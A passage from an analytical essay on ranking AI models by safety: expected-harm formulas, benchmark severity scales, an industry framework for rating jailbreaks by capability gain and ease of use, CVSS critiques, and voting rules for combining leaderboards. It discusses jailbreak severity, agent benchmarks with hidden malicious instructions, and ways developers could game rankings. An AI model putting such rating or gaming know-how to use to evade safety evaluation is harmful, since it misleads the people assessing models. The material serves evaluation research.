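Risk engineers deal with this by multiplying how often something goes wrong by how bad it is when it does. Applied to an AI model, the calculation is

expected harm = the sum, over all harm categories, of exposure × failure rate × severity.

Exposure is how many requests in a given category the model receives in real use over a period such as a month. The failure rate is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. Severity again means the harm done if someone acts on the answer, and the tester has to measure it in the same unit for every category. She also has to assume that people act on the same share of harmful answers in each category, or adjust the severity figures if they don't. A benchmark can estimate the failure rate, but estimates of exposure and severity have to come from other sources.

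Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a month that could lead to mild harm and 10 that could lead to grave harm. Model P fails on 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, so it averages 1,000 mild failures and 0.5 grave ones a month. Model Q fails on 2% of the first group and 30% of the second, so it averages 200 mild failures and 3 grave ones.

P has 800 more mild failures than Q and 2.5 fewer grave ones. P is safer only if a grave failure is more than 320 times as bad as a mild one (800 ÷ 2.5 = 320). The table gives each model's expected harm in units of one mild failure.

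| A grave failure is as bad as | Model P | Model Q | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mild failure | 1,000.5 | 203 | Q |
| 100 mild failures | 1,050 | 500 | Q |
| 320 mild failures | 1,160 | 1,160 | Equal |
| 1,000 mild failures | 1,500 | 3,200 | P |
| 10,000 mild failures | 6,000 | 30,200 | P |

The plain average of the two failure rates is 7.5% for P and 16% for Q, so it favors P. The average gives the two rates equal weight. One mild failure is a ten-thousandth of the month's mild requests, and one grave failure is a tenth of the grave requests, so in this example the average counts one grave failure as 1,000 mild ones. If the tester instead pooled all 10,010 requests and counted failures, she would give every failure the same weight, and Q would win easily. Both seemingly neutral methods therefore use a severity ratio, 1,000 for the average and 1 for the pooled count, without basing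 it on a judgment about harm.

The break-even ratio also depends on who uses the chatbot. If users sent 100 grave requests a month instead of 10, P would be safer as long as a grave failure was more than 32 times as bad as a mild one. If they sent only two, a grave failure would have to be more than 1,600 times as bad.

### How benchmarks grade severity

Few benchmarks collect the data this calculation needs. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed for gaps in coverage, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

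A severity scale from 1 to 5 isn't enough for the calculation either, because the tester also needs to know how far apart the levels are. If she averages the grades, she assumes that going from 1 to 2 adds as much harm as going from 4 to 5. That is very unlikely when the low grades cover insults and the high grades cover help with weapons.

The simplest way to account for severity is to ignore the milder failures. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard that the company retired in January 2025, tested models with 1,000 prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful answers. It classed violations as high or low harm and ranked models only by the number of high-harm ones. A model therefore couldn't offset dangerous answers by avoiding mild failures. But a model with 300 low-harm violations would rank level with a model that had none, if both had the same number of high-harm violations.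 The ranking also counted all high-harm violations equally.

Yu and colleagues tried a finer scale in their own small benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They started with an existing clinical scale that grades how urgently a young person's problem needs action, from 0 to 3, and worked with experts to convert the four grades to severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A problem graded 3 therefore counts ten times as much as one graded 1, instead of three times as much. Other experts might have chosen a ratio of 20 or 5, but anyone who disagrees can at least see the number and change it.

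### From failure rates to exposure

In the same review, Yu and colleagues tried to add exposure to benchmark results for one model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. For each kind of request, they multiplied the share of test prompts the model didn't refuse by how common such requests were in records of real conversations. The model refused about 90% of test prompts both for sexual content and for violence and extremism, so the two risks looked similar on the benchmark alone.

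The formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and extremism and about 0.0090 for sexual content, or about 15 and 90 expected failures per 10,000 queries. The figure for sexual content is about six times as high, even though the two categories have nearly the same benchmark score. The newest version of the review still lists values for these categories that don't follow from its formula. Those values also contradict its appendix, which correctly describes the figure for sexual content as higher but overstates the gap as an order of magnitude.

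Yu and colleagues say that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category because the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The order can change once a tester adds the categories together, as it does with P and Q when the number of grave requests changes.

These adjusted figures still don't measure how often real harm occurs. Benchmark prompts are written to draw out harmful answers, while real users asking about the same topic often have innocent purposes. A novelist describing a battle and a man planning an attack might both ask about violence, but a model's failure rate on prompts like the attacker's is little evidence of what happens in conversations like the novelist's. Even when a model gives a harmful answer to someone who wants one, that person may do nothing with it or already have found the same information elsewhere.

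Yu and colleagues follow some of these later steps in an example about copyright. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, or about 3.65 million queries a year. They then make four further estimates:

- About 1% of queries, or 36,500, use a known jailbreak.
- GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of jailbreak prompts that ask for copyrighted material, which gives 219 failures.
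- About 0.2% of failures lead to a lawsuit or payment, which gives 0.44 cases a year.
- A typical court award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000.

Two of these numbers are stand-ins. The 1% covers jailbreaks for any purpose, because nobody knows what share of them seek copyrighted text. The 0.2% comes from comparing American copyright lawsuits with takedown notices. Copyright owners send notices only for copies they find, and most of the 219 failures would probably stay in private chats. Yu and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a forecast, but it is still useful for showing how 219 benchmark-style failures can amount to less than one expected legal case.

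A score weighted by exposure can also reflect a model's popularity instead of its safety. In the teenage mental health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden of potential harm is about 14 times as high. They assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol about 20 times as many conversations. Its estimated burden per conversation is therefore about 30% lower than Claude's.

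A public health official deciding which company to call first would want the total, while a parent choosing an app would want the figure per conversation, which here favors the other model. A ranking of models by expected harm therefore has to assume the same amount of use for every model, or it will rank the most widely used models lower because of their popularity.

### A severity rating for jailbreaks

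AI companies have begun to build severity ratings for the narrower purpose of deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components, grouped under severity and likelihood, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

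| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer | Abilities close to those of a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | A novice can use it with little effort |
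| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain matters most, and the Forum uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't earn a high rating just because it is famous and easy to use. Gain is measured against what attackers can already get, so the baseline moves as other models and tools improve, and a score of zero in 2028 may not mean what it meant in 2026. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

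Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July 2026, with an example of how a moving baseline affects ratings. In the example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. That would be a serious jailbreak. The same discovery today would be rated zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it would be a problem on a leaderboard, where a model's score could improve because its competitors had become more dangerous.

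Adding scores for severity and likelihood ranks jailbreaks in the same order as the expected harm formula, which multiplies severity by likelihood, if each extra point stands for the same multiple of risk. If every point made a jailbreak five times as dangerous, two extra points would make it 25 times as dangerous, whichever components they came from. Anthropic describes the levels of its scale as roughly exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. But if a point of capability gain multiplied the risk by 100 and a point of ease of discovery only doubled it, a plain sum would put many jailbreaks in the wrong order. Using capability gain as a floor and ceiling presumably reduces that problem.

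Kumari reports in *Explained* that version 1.0 of the framework is an initial release, that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks, and that the Forum invited comments on it until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime. The framework rates individual jailbreaks, not models, and all of them concern cyberattacks, so its users don't have to compare a cyberattack with advice that leads to a suicide.

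### Criticism of CVSS

The Forum's draft is loosely modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Yu and colleagues recommend CVSS as an example of a severity scale with proper foundations, but many security researchers would disagree.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) quotes an earlier critique that the CVSS formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified." CVSS converts verbal categories into decimals. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the values for version 3.1, in which a flaw that attackers can reach over a network gets 0.85 for that factor and one that requires local access gets 0.55. The formula multiplies several of these numbers into a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit, then adds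 a separate score for its impact. The 2023 paper also describes user research in which 38% of evaluations gave a flaw a different severity from the one in the official American database.

The same study repeats the complaint that companies often treat the CVSS base score, the part most people look at, as a measure of risk, although it is meant to measure severity. The base score doesn't account for who is running the software. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects that two organizations can get the same score for the same flaw even if one is far better able to withstand an attack. CVSS has optional metrics that adjust the score for a particular organization, but the organization has to fill them in.

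Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared CVSS with three other scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little, including on which flaws were most urgent. They also sorted so many flaws into so few groups that a security team would struggle to decide which to fix first. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), for example, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, but not how much damage they would do.

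CVSS did fairly well in one test, tending to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. EPSS gave fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws a probability of exploitation above 50% before officials confirmed the attacks. Koscinski and colleagues call this a failure to predict exploitation, but a good forecaster of rare events mostly gives low probabilities, even to the events that happen. A fairer test would check whether about one in ten of the flaws that EPSS rated at 10% were exploited within the month.

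Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) applies these lessons to AI. The same jailbreak could make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing or let an attacker take over a model that controls a company's servers. A score for the jailbreak alone would be the same in both cases. Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't adjust such scores to their own circumstances, because most never did so for CVSS. It also reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision tree.

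As Koscinski and colleagues describe it, people using that tree consider whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them and what damage it could do to the organization's work and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. Nobody has to assign points to an irreversible injury, but someone still has to judge severity when deciding which combinations of answers lead to which instruction. Those judgments are easier to read in a tree than in a numerical formula.

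### Whether some harms lack a common measure

To compare P with Q, a tester must say how many mild failures are as bad as one grave failure. Some philosophers doubt that such a number exists for every pair of harms. Ruth Chang, in her introduction to the 1997 collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two versions of this doubt. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if nobody can truthfully say how one ranks against the other. A ranking requires only that the models be comparable, but calculating expected harm also requires a common unit.

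The best-known argument that some things lack a precise common measure uses a small improvement. Suppose model R sometimes reveals private medical records and model S sometimes gives dangerous advice to people who are starving themselves. A careful tester studies both and can't say that either is safer. R's developer then prevents one in every 10,000 of its leaks. The tester would probably still not call R safer than S. But if the two models had been exactly equally safe before, any improvement to R would have made it the safer one, so they can't have been exactly equal.

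Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, took cases like this as a sign that the two options can't be compared. Chang disagreed in her 2002 paper *The Possibility of Parity*. She pointed out that different kinds of things are easy to compare when they are very unequal in quality. Mozart, for example, was clearly a better artist than a terrible sculptor. If the sculptor improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one of those steps makes him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par," a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

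Her argument applies well to AI harms. One usable weapon instruction is clearly worse than one insult, though the two are very different in kind. Comparison is hard when neither harm is clearly worse, and a leaderboard cannot show that two models are on a par. Giving them the same score would also be wrong, because the smallest improvement to either model would break the tie.

John Broome's 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* offered a simpler explanation, that "better than" is vague, like "bald," with no sharp boundary. The tester might also be ignorant. If she knew what happened to every person affected by R and S, she might see at once which was safer. More research would help with ignorance but would do little about vagueness or parity.

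A more radical view is that no number of small harms can add up to one grave harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast, but Scanlon thinks the station should do it however many millions are watching. Many people share that intuition. But a ranking that applied this view strictly would let even a tiny difference in grave failures outweigh any number of mild ones. Tests can't measure tiny differences reliably, so chance would often decide the order.

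Despite these doubts, every choice between models implies a trade-off anyway. A hospital that picks P over Q accepts 800 more mild failures a month to avoid 2.5 grave ones. Suppose it also runs a second chatbot, and rejects a filter that would prevent 2.5 grave failures a month there but cause 125 more mild ones. Those choices are a mistake by the hospital's own standards, because choosing Q and the filter would have led to the same number of grave failures across the two chatbots and 675 fewer mild ones a month. The hospital can avoid such mistakes by deciding how many mild failures it will accept to prevent one grave failure, and using that ratio for every choice.

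This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't prove that one ratio is correct. Someone who chooses a career in medicine over one in music has not discovered how many hours of music equal an hour of medicine. The argument also applies more to the hospital, which has to choose a model, than to the maker of a public leaderboard, who doesn't have to choose for it. If reasonable people put the severity ratio anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000, they can all agree that P is safer than Q. If their range runs from 100 to 10,000, the order depends on whose ratio the leaderboard uses.

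### Rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, testers know neither the probability nor the severity well. Even if a model refuses all of 1,000 relevant prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a failure, and the prompts would have to resemble what real attackers will try.

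Suppose P and Q both pass such a test of 1,000 prompts on a third kind of harm, one ten million times as bad as a mild failure. With ten requests of this kind a month, a failure rate of 0.3% would add expected harm equal to 300,000 mild failures, while a rate of zero would add none. The 800 mild failures that separate P from Q would then hardly matter, and the ranking would depend on a difference that the test was far too small to detect.

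Averages are also a poor guide when failures come in clusters. If failures on the ten grave requests were independent, P's average of half a grave failure a month would mean about a 40% chance of at least one in a given month. But once someone finds a working jailbreak, others can copy it, so the same average could come from several years without grave failures followed by dozens in one week. The expected harm formula gives both patterns the same total, although emergency services might cope with one attack and be overwhelmed by several at once.

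Severity is just as difficult to estimate, because a few extreme cases can make up most of the average. This is true even in the copyright example. Yu and colleagues used an award of $31,591, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, where awards two standard deviations away are about $345 and $2.9 million. To calculate an expected cost, they needed the ordinary average, which the largest awards pull upward. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, or roughly $400,000, and the expected cost would be about $177,000 a year instead of $14,000. Yu and colleagues had data on 202 awards, but there are no comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate an average.

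Experts can estimate such risks without past cases, but a very low estimate may be less reliable than it looks, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake. If the chance is really one in a thousand when the analysis is wrong, the overall chance is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so models with estimates of one in a billion and one in ten billion would be practically indistinguishable.

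Some safety researchers reject this kind of calculation for AI altogether. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software, which estimates for separate components don't capture. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields still calculate probabilities, but they treat the results as rough, add safety margins and use them to find the largest sources of risk.

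A developer can reasonably use rough estimates of expected harm to decide what to fix first, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show which of two problems is a thousand times worse. Such estimates are much less reliable for ranking models. Leading models may differ by a factor of two or three on the worst harms, and a tenfold error in either model's estimated probability would be enough to reverse their order.

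## Combining rankings by voting rules

A tester could rank the models separately on each scenario or harm category, then combine the rankings with a voting rule, treating each scenario or category as a voter and each model as a candidate. She might try this if she can't say how many mild failures are as bad as one grave failure. Because the method uses only the order of the models on each test, she could also use it to combine results that she can't sensibly add, such as an attack success rate from one test and severity grades from 1 to 7 from another.

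*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark cardinal if it combines scores and ordinal if it combines only rankings. HELM Safety is cardinal because it averages scores. HELM, Stanford's broader test of language models, is ordinal because it orders models by how often each one outperforms another.

### Three ways to count votes

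Majority comparison compares models two at a time. Model A beats model B if A is the safer one in more scenarios than B is. A model that beats every other model is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such contests in the 18th century.

The Borda count uses each scenario's whole ranking. With three models, the safest model in a scenario gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The tester adds up each model's points across all scenarios.

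Mean win rate is the share of a model's comparisons that it wins. With three models and five scenarios, each model has ten comparisons, two in each scenario, so a model that wins six has a rate of 0.6. A model's Borda points in a scenario are the number of models it beats there, so if there are no ties, the Borda count and mean win rate rank the models in the same order.

### When no model is best

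Majority comparison can fail to produce an order at all. Suppose three models have these results.

| Scenario | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A | B | C |
| Self-harm | B | C | A |
| Weapons | C | A | B |

Suppose a tester compares three models in fraud, weapons and self-harm scenarios. Model A is safer than B on fraud and weapons, B is safer than C on fraud and self-harm, and C is safer than A on self-harm and weapons. Whichever model the tester ranks first, another is safer in two of the three scenarios. The Borda count gives each model three points, so they tie.

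Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this pattern in HELM's results for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They treated accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. On formal logic, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 for accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 for speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 for brevity. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many combinations for cycles, this shows that cycles occur in real results but not that they are common.

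### How a new model can change the order

The Borda count and mean win rate never produce cycles, but adding a model can reverse how they rank two others. Suppose A is safer than B in three of five scenarios, so A ranks first. A tester then adds model C, and the full order is A, B, C in those three scenarios and B, C, A in the other two. Both methods now rank B first, with a mean win rate of 70% to A's 60%, although the order of A and B hasn't changed in any scenario.

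| Model | Win rate before C | Win rate after C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 (0.6) | 6 of 10 (0.6) |
| B | 2 of 5 (0.4) | 7 of 10 (0.7) |
| C | – | 2 of 10 (0.2) |

B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and A is still safer than B in three of the five scenarios. C ranks just below B in every scenario, as a slightly worse version of B would. B's developer could therefore overtake A by submitting a weaker copy of its own model. This wouldn't work under majority comparison, because A would still beat B three to two.

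Mean win rate in effect measures the gap between two models by counting how many others fall between them. A defender of the rule could argue that C's results are therefore relevant, because B comes second when it loses to A, while A comes last when it loses to B, which suggests that A loses by wider margins. But the count depends on which models companies have released, and ten nearly identical models could all fit into a gap of one percentage point.

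*Beyond Arrow* also has a real example of this. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

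In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that anyone who combines rankings has to accept some flaw of this kind. Applied to safety tests, his theorem concerns four conditions:

- The rule gives a consistent overall ranking, without cycles, whatever the rankings in the separate scenarios are.
- If A is safer than B in every scenario, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on which of those two is safer in each scenario, and not on any other model.
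- No single scenario settles the overall order regardless of all the others.

With at least three models and two scenarios, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four.

A simpler version, for rules that treat all models and all scenarios alike, follows from the cycle on fraud, self-harm and weapons. Under the third condition, the rule must rank each pair using only its two-to-one split. If the majority wins, A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. If the minority wins, the cycle runs the other way. The rule must therefore treat every two-to-one split as a tie. But suppose the three scenarios give the orders A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. A and C split two to one, and so do C and B, so A ties with C and C ties with B. A must then tie with B, although A is safer than B in all three scenarios.

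Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that give scenarios unequal weights. The only rules that meet the first three conditions are dictatorships, in which one scenario decides the order of any two models it doesn't rank as tied. Choosing only a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on combining people's views about how AI should behave, points to a similar theorem for that case.

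The theorem shows that no rule can meet all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that every leaderboard goes wrong, and designers can choose which condition to give up. Majority comparison fails the first condition, mean win rate fails the third, and ranking models by their weapons results alone fails the fourth.

### Why averages escape the theorem

Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to averages, which use the size of each score as well as the order, though critics sometimes cite it against overall scores in general. Adding model C can't change A's or B's average, so it can't change which of the two ranks higher. But averaging assumes that a point on one harm is comparable with a point on another, which depends on whether the harms share a common unit.

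The choice of scale shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose A leads B by 10 points on a fraud test scored from 0 to 100, and B leads A by half a point on a self-harm test graded from 1 to 7. If the tester rescales the self-harm test to run from 0 to 100, B's lead becomes 8.3 points and A has the higher average.

She could instead rescale each test so that the worst model's result becomes 0 and the best becomes 100. If fraud scores run from 50 to 100 and self-harm grades from 3 to 5, A's lead on fraud becomes 20 points and B's lead on self-harm becomes 25, so B has the higher average. If someone then adds a very unsafe model with a self-harm grade of 1, B's lead on self-harm shrinks to 12.5 points and A has the higher average again. As with mean win rate, adding a model can reverse the order of two others, because the scales depend on which models are on the list.

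### Voting rules on real benchmarks

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov et al., 2022) tried eight voting rules on benchmarks of ability, including GLUE, a test of English language skills, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. One experiment started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. The table gives the average count over 50 runs for the arithmetic mean and five of the eight rules.

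| Rule | What it counts | Changes on GLUE (30 systems) | Changes on SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority losses | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Size of a system's worst majority defeat | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | First places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Number of systems beaten on each task | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

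The mean's zeros follow from arithmetic, so they aren't evidence that its order is right. Minimax and plurality were stable partly because they left many systems tied, 21 and 25 respectively on GLUE. The choice of rule also changed the winner on SuperGLUE, where an AI system had the highest average but the human baseline came first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall.

Rofin and colleagues also found that only 10 of the 22 SuperGLUE entries could become Condorcet winners under any choice of task weights. A buyer who wanted a Condorcet winner could therefore rule out the other 12 without deciding which tasks mattered most.

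In one experiment, they ranked seven older language models on performance, computational efficiency and one kind of harm, social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. When every measure had one vote, the Borda count favored small, efficient models, largely because there were four measures of efficiency for every task. They then gave performance 40% of the weight and the other two concerns 30% each, and DistilBERT came first. When they kept those weights but first made a separate ranking for each concern, ALBERT came first. Voting rules therefore don't prevent a concern from gaining influence merely because a benchmark has more measures of it.

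Mean win rate is harder to rig by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place overall, assuming that training on a task ranks the model first on that task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under majority comparison.

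Suppose the leader wins 95% of its comparisons and a middling model wins half on every task. Training the middling model to the top of 21 tasks would raise its win rate to about 94%, so it would need to top a 22nd to overtake the leader. Averaging scores rewards the size of a lead, so very high scores on fewer tasks can be enough. This is a good argument for mean win rate where cheating is the main worry, but a developer can still game it by submitting a weaker copy of its model, especially when few models are on the list.

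### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt asked whether a benchmark can include very different tasks and still give a stable ranking. They measured diversity from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings have nothing in common. They measured sensitivity by how much they could disturb the overall ranking with changes that shouldn't affect it.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers calculated the effect of replacing some correct answers in each task's answer key with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models' scores on a task without changing their order, so it works like lowering the task's weight. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then added weaker models chosen to change that order.

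More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to disturbances. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed places was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst disturbance reversed 12% of pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of pairs could change places.

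These are worst cases, in which a task could lose about 99% of its influence. When every task had to keep at least half of its influence, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, but at least one of its 100 models could still move about 45 places. Only one of the 18 benchmarks, a set of 20 tasks on nudity in generated images, concerns safety, so the study can't establish how strong the trade-off is for safety tests.

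The logic should carry over, because weights matter more when tests disagree. But an unstable order isn't always a defect in the benchmark. If one model is safer on fraud and another on weapons, their order should change with how much weight each harm gets. A tester could get a very stable ranking from 20 versions of the same fraud test, but a buyer would learn nothing from it about weapons.

### When majority voting gives a consistent order

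Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real tests don't produce every possible set. *Beyond Arrow* examines three patterns that prevent cycles.

In the first, the models form a line, and each test ranks one model first and ranks those on either side lower the further they are from it. Suppose A is permissive, B is moderate and C is cautious. A test of harmless requests might give the order A, B, C, a test of harmful requests C, B, A, and a mixed test B, A, C. B beats A and C, and A beats C, each by two tests to one, so the combined order is B, A, C. Real models might not form such a line, because some are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

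In the second pattern, any set of three or more models can be divided into two groups so that every test ranks one group entirely above the other. In the third, any two tests disagree about at most one pair of models. Majority comparison gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions if the third pattern holds, or if either of the first two holds and the number of tests is odd.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures on each MMLU subject, nearly 200,000 cases in all. Majority comparison was consistent in 93.7% of these cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three measures, the result depended heavily on how similar those measures were.

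| Measures used as voters | Consistent majority order (%) |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100.0 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8 |

These figures probably overstate how well majority comparison works. Sixty of the 83 sets had only three to five models, while a public leaderboard may have dozens, and the three patterns were less common in larger sets. The figures also come from tests of ability and efficiency rather than safety. By analogy, several tests of refusing harmful requests would probably agree well enough to avoid cycles, and adding tests of over-refusal would make cycles more likely.

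When the full order isn't consistent, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Forty gave a consistent order, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the original list.

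### Voting with safety results

If each of the five benchmarks in the November 2025 HELM Safety scores has one vote, there are no cycles among the six models, and the majority order matches the order of their averages. Mean win rate, with ties counted as half a win, gives the same order, from 0.80 for GPT-5 to 0.18 for Grok-4. There are also no cycles among the seven SEAM agents with published results for six families of harm, and their majority order matches the order of their averages.

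Voting changes how much each HELM Safety benchmark matters. HarmBench accounted for most of the differences between the averages, but in a vote it counts as one of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats DeepSeek R1 three votes to two. If DeepSeek had scored 0.05 higher on XSTest, it would have won three to two, even though it responded unsafely to 53% of HarmBench's requests and Gemini to 35%. Gemini would still have had the higher average.

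A vote can also rest on a difference too small to trust. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the instructions to an AI judge. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two versions. The rankings of the safest and least safe models were stable, and most reversals were among the four in the middle. The small score changes behind these reversals would barely affect an average, but under majority comparison each reversal switches a whole vote.

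Safety benchmarks for AI agents are the hardest case for voting. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful tasks, malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and breaking rules to reach a goal. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. W was 0.10, below the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings, so there was no sign that the rankings agreed.

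In SEAM, by contrast, agents that were safer on one family of harm were nearly always safer on the rest. SEAM used one method for all its families, while the four agent benchmarks differ in method as well as in the risks they test, so differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose not to combine their results into one leaderboard. A voting rule would still have ranked the models, but with so little agreement the ranking would have depended heavily on the rule and on which models were included.

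### Choosing a rule still takes a view about harm

An example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* shows how much the results of different voting rules can differ. In the table, the example's 23 voters represent 23 safety scenarios.

| Number of scenarios | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
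| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each model wins under one of three voting rules. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff removes the model with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the most decisive to the least and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A (15 to 8) and B over C (13 to 10) but skips A over B, so B wins.

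A tester can't use Arrow's theorem to choose among these results. If she mainly wants to avoid a model that is often the worst available, she has a reason to choose C, which is least safe in only four scenarios, compared with eight for B and 11 for A. But that choice treats all 23 scenarios as equally important. If C's four bad scenarios all concern weapons and the other 19 concern insults, she would probably want to give the weapons scenarios extra votes. To decide how many, she would have to make the judgment she hoped to avoid by voting, which is how much worse the weapons failures are.

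## Separate leaderboards for separate scenarios

A tester can publish a separate leaderboard for each scenario or kind of harm instead of combining the results. She then doesn't have to decide how to weigh insults against weapons failures, and buyers can look at the leaderboards they need. Microsoft, FAR.AI and Gray Swan have published narrower rankings of this sort, though Microsoft also keeps an overall ranking.

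### Microsoft's five boards

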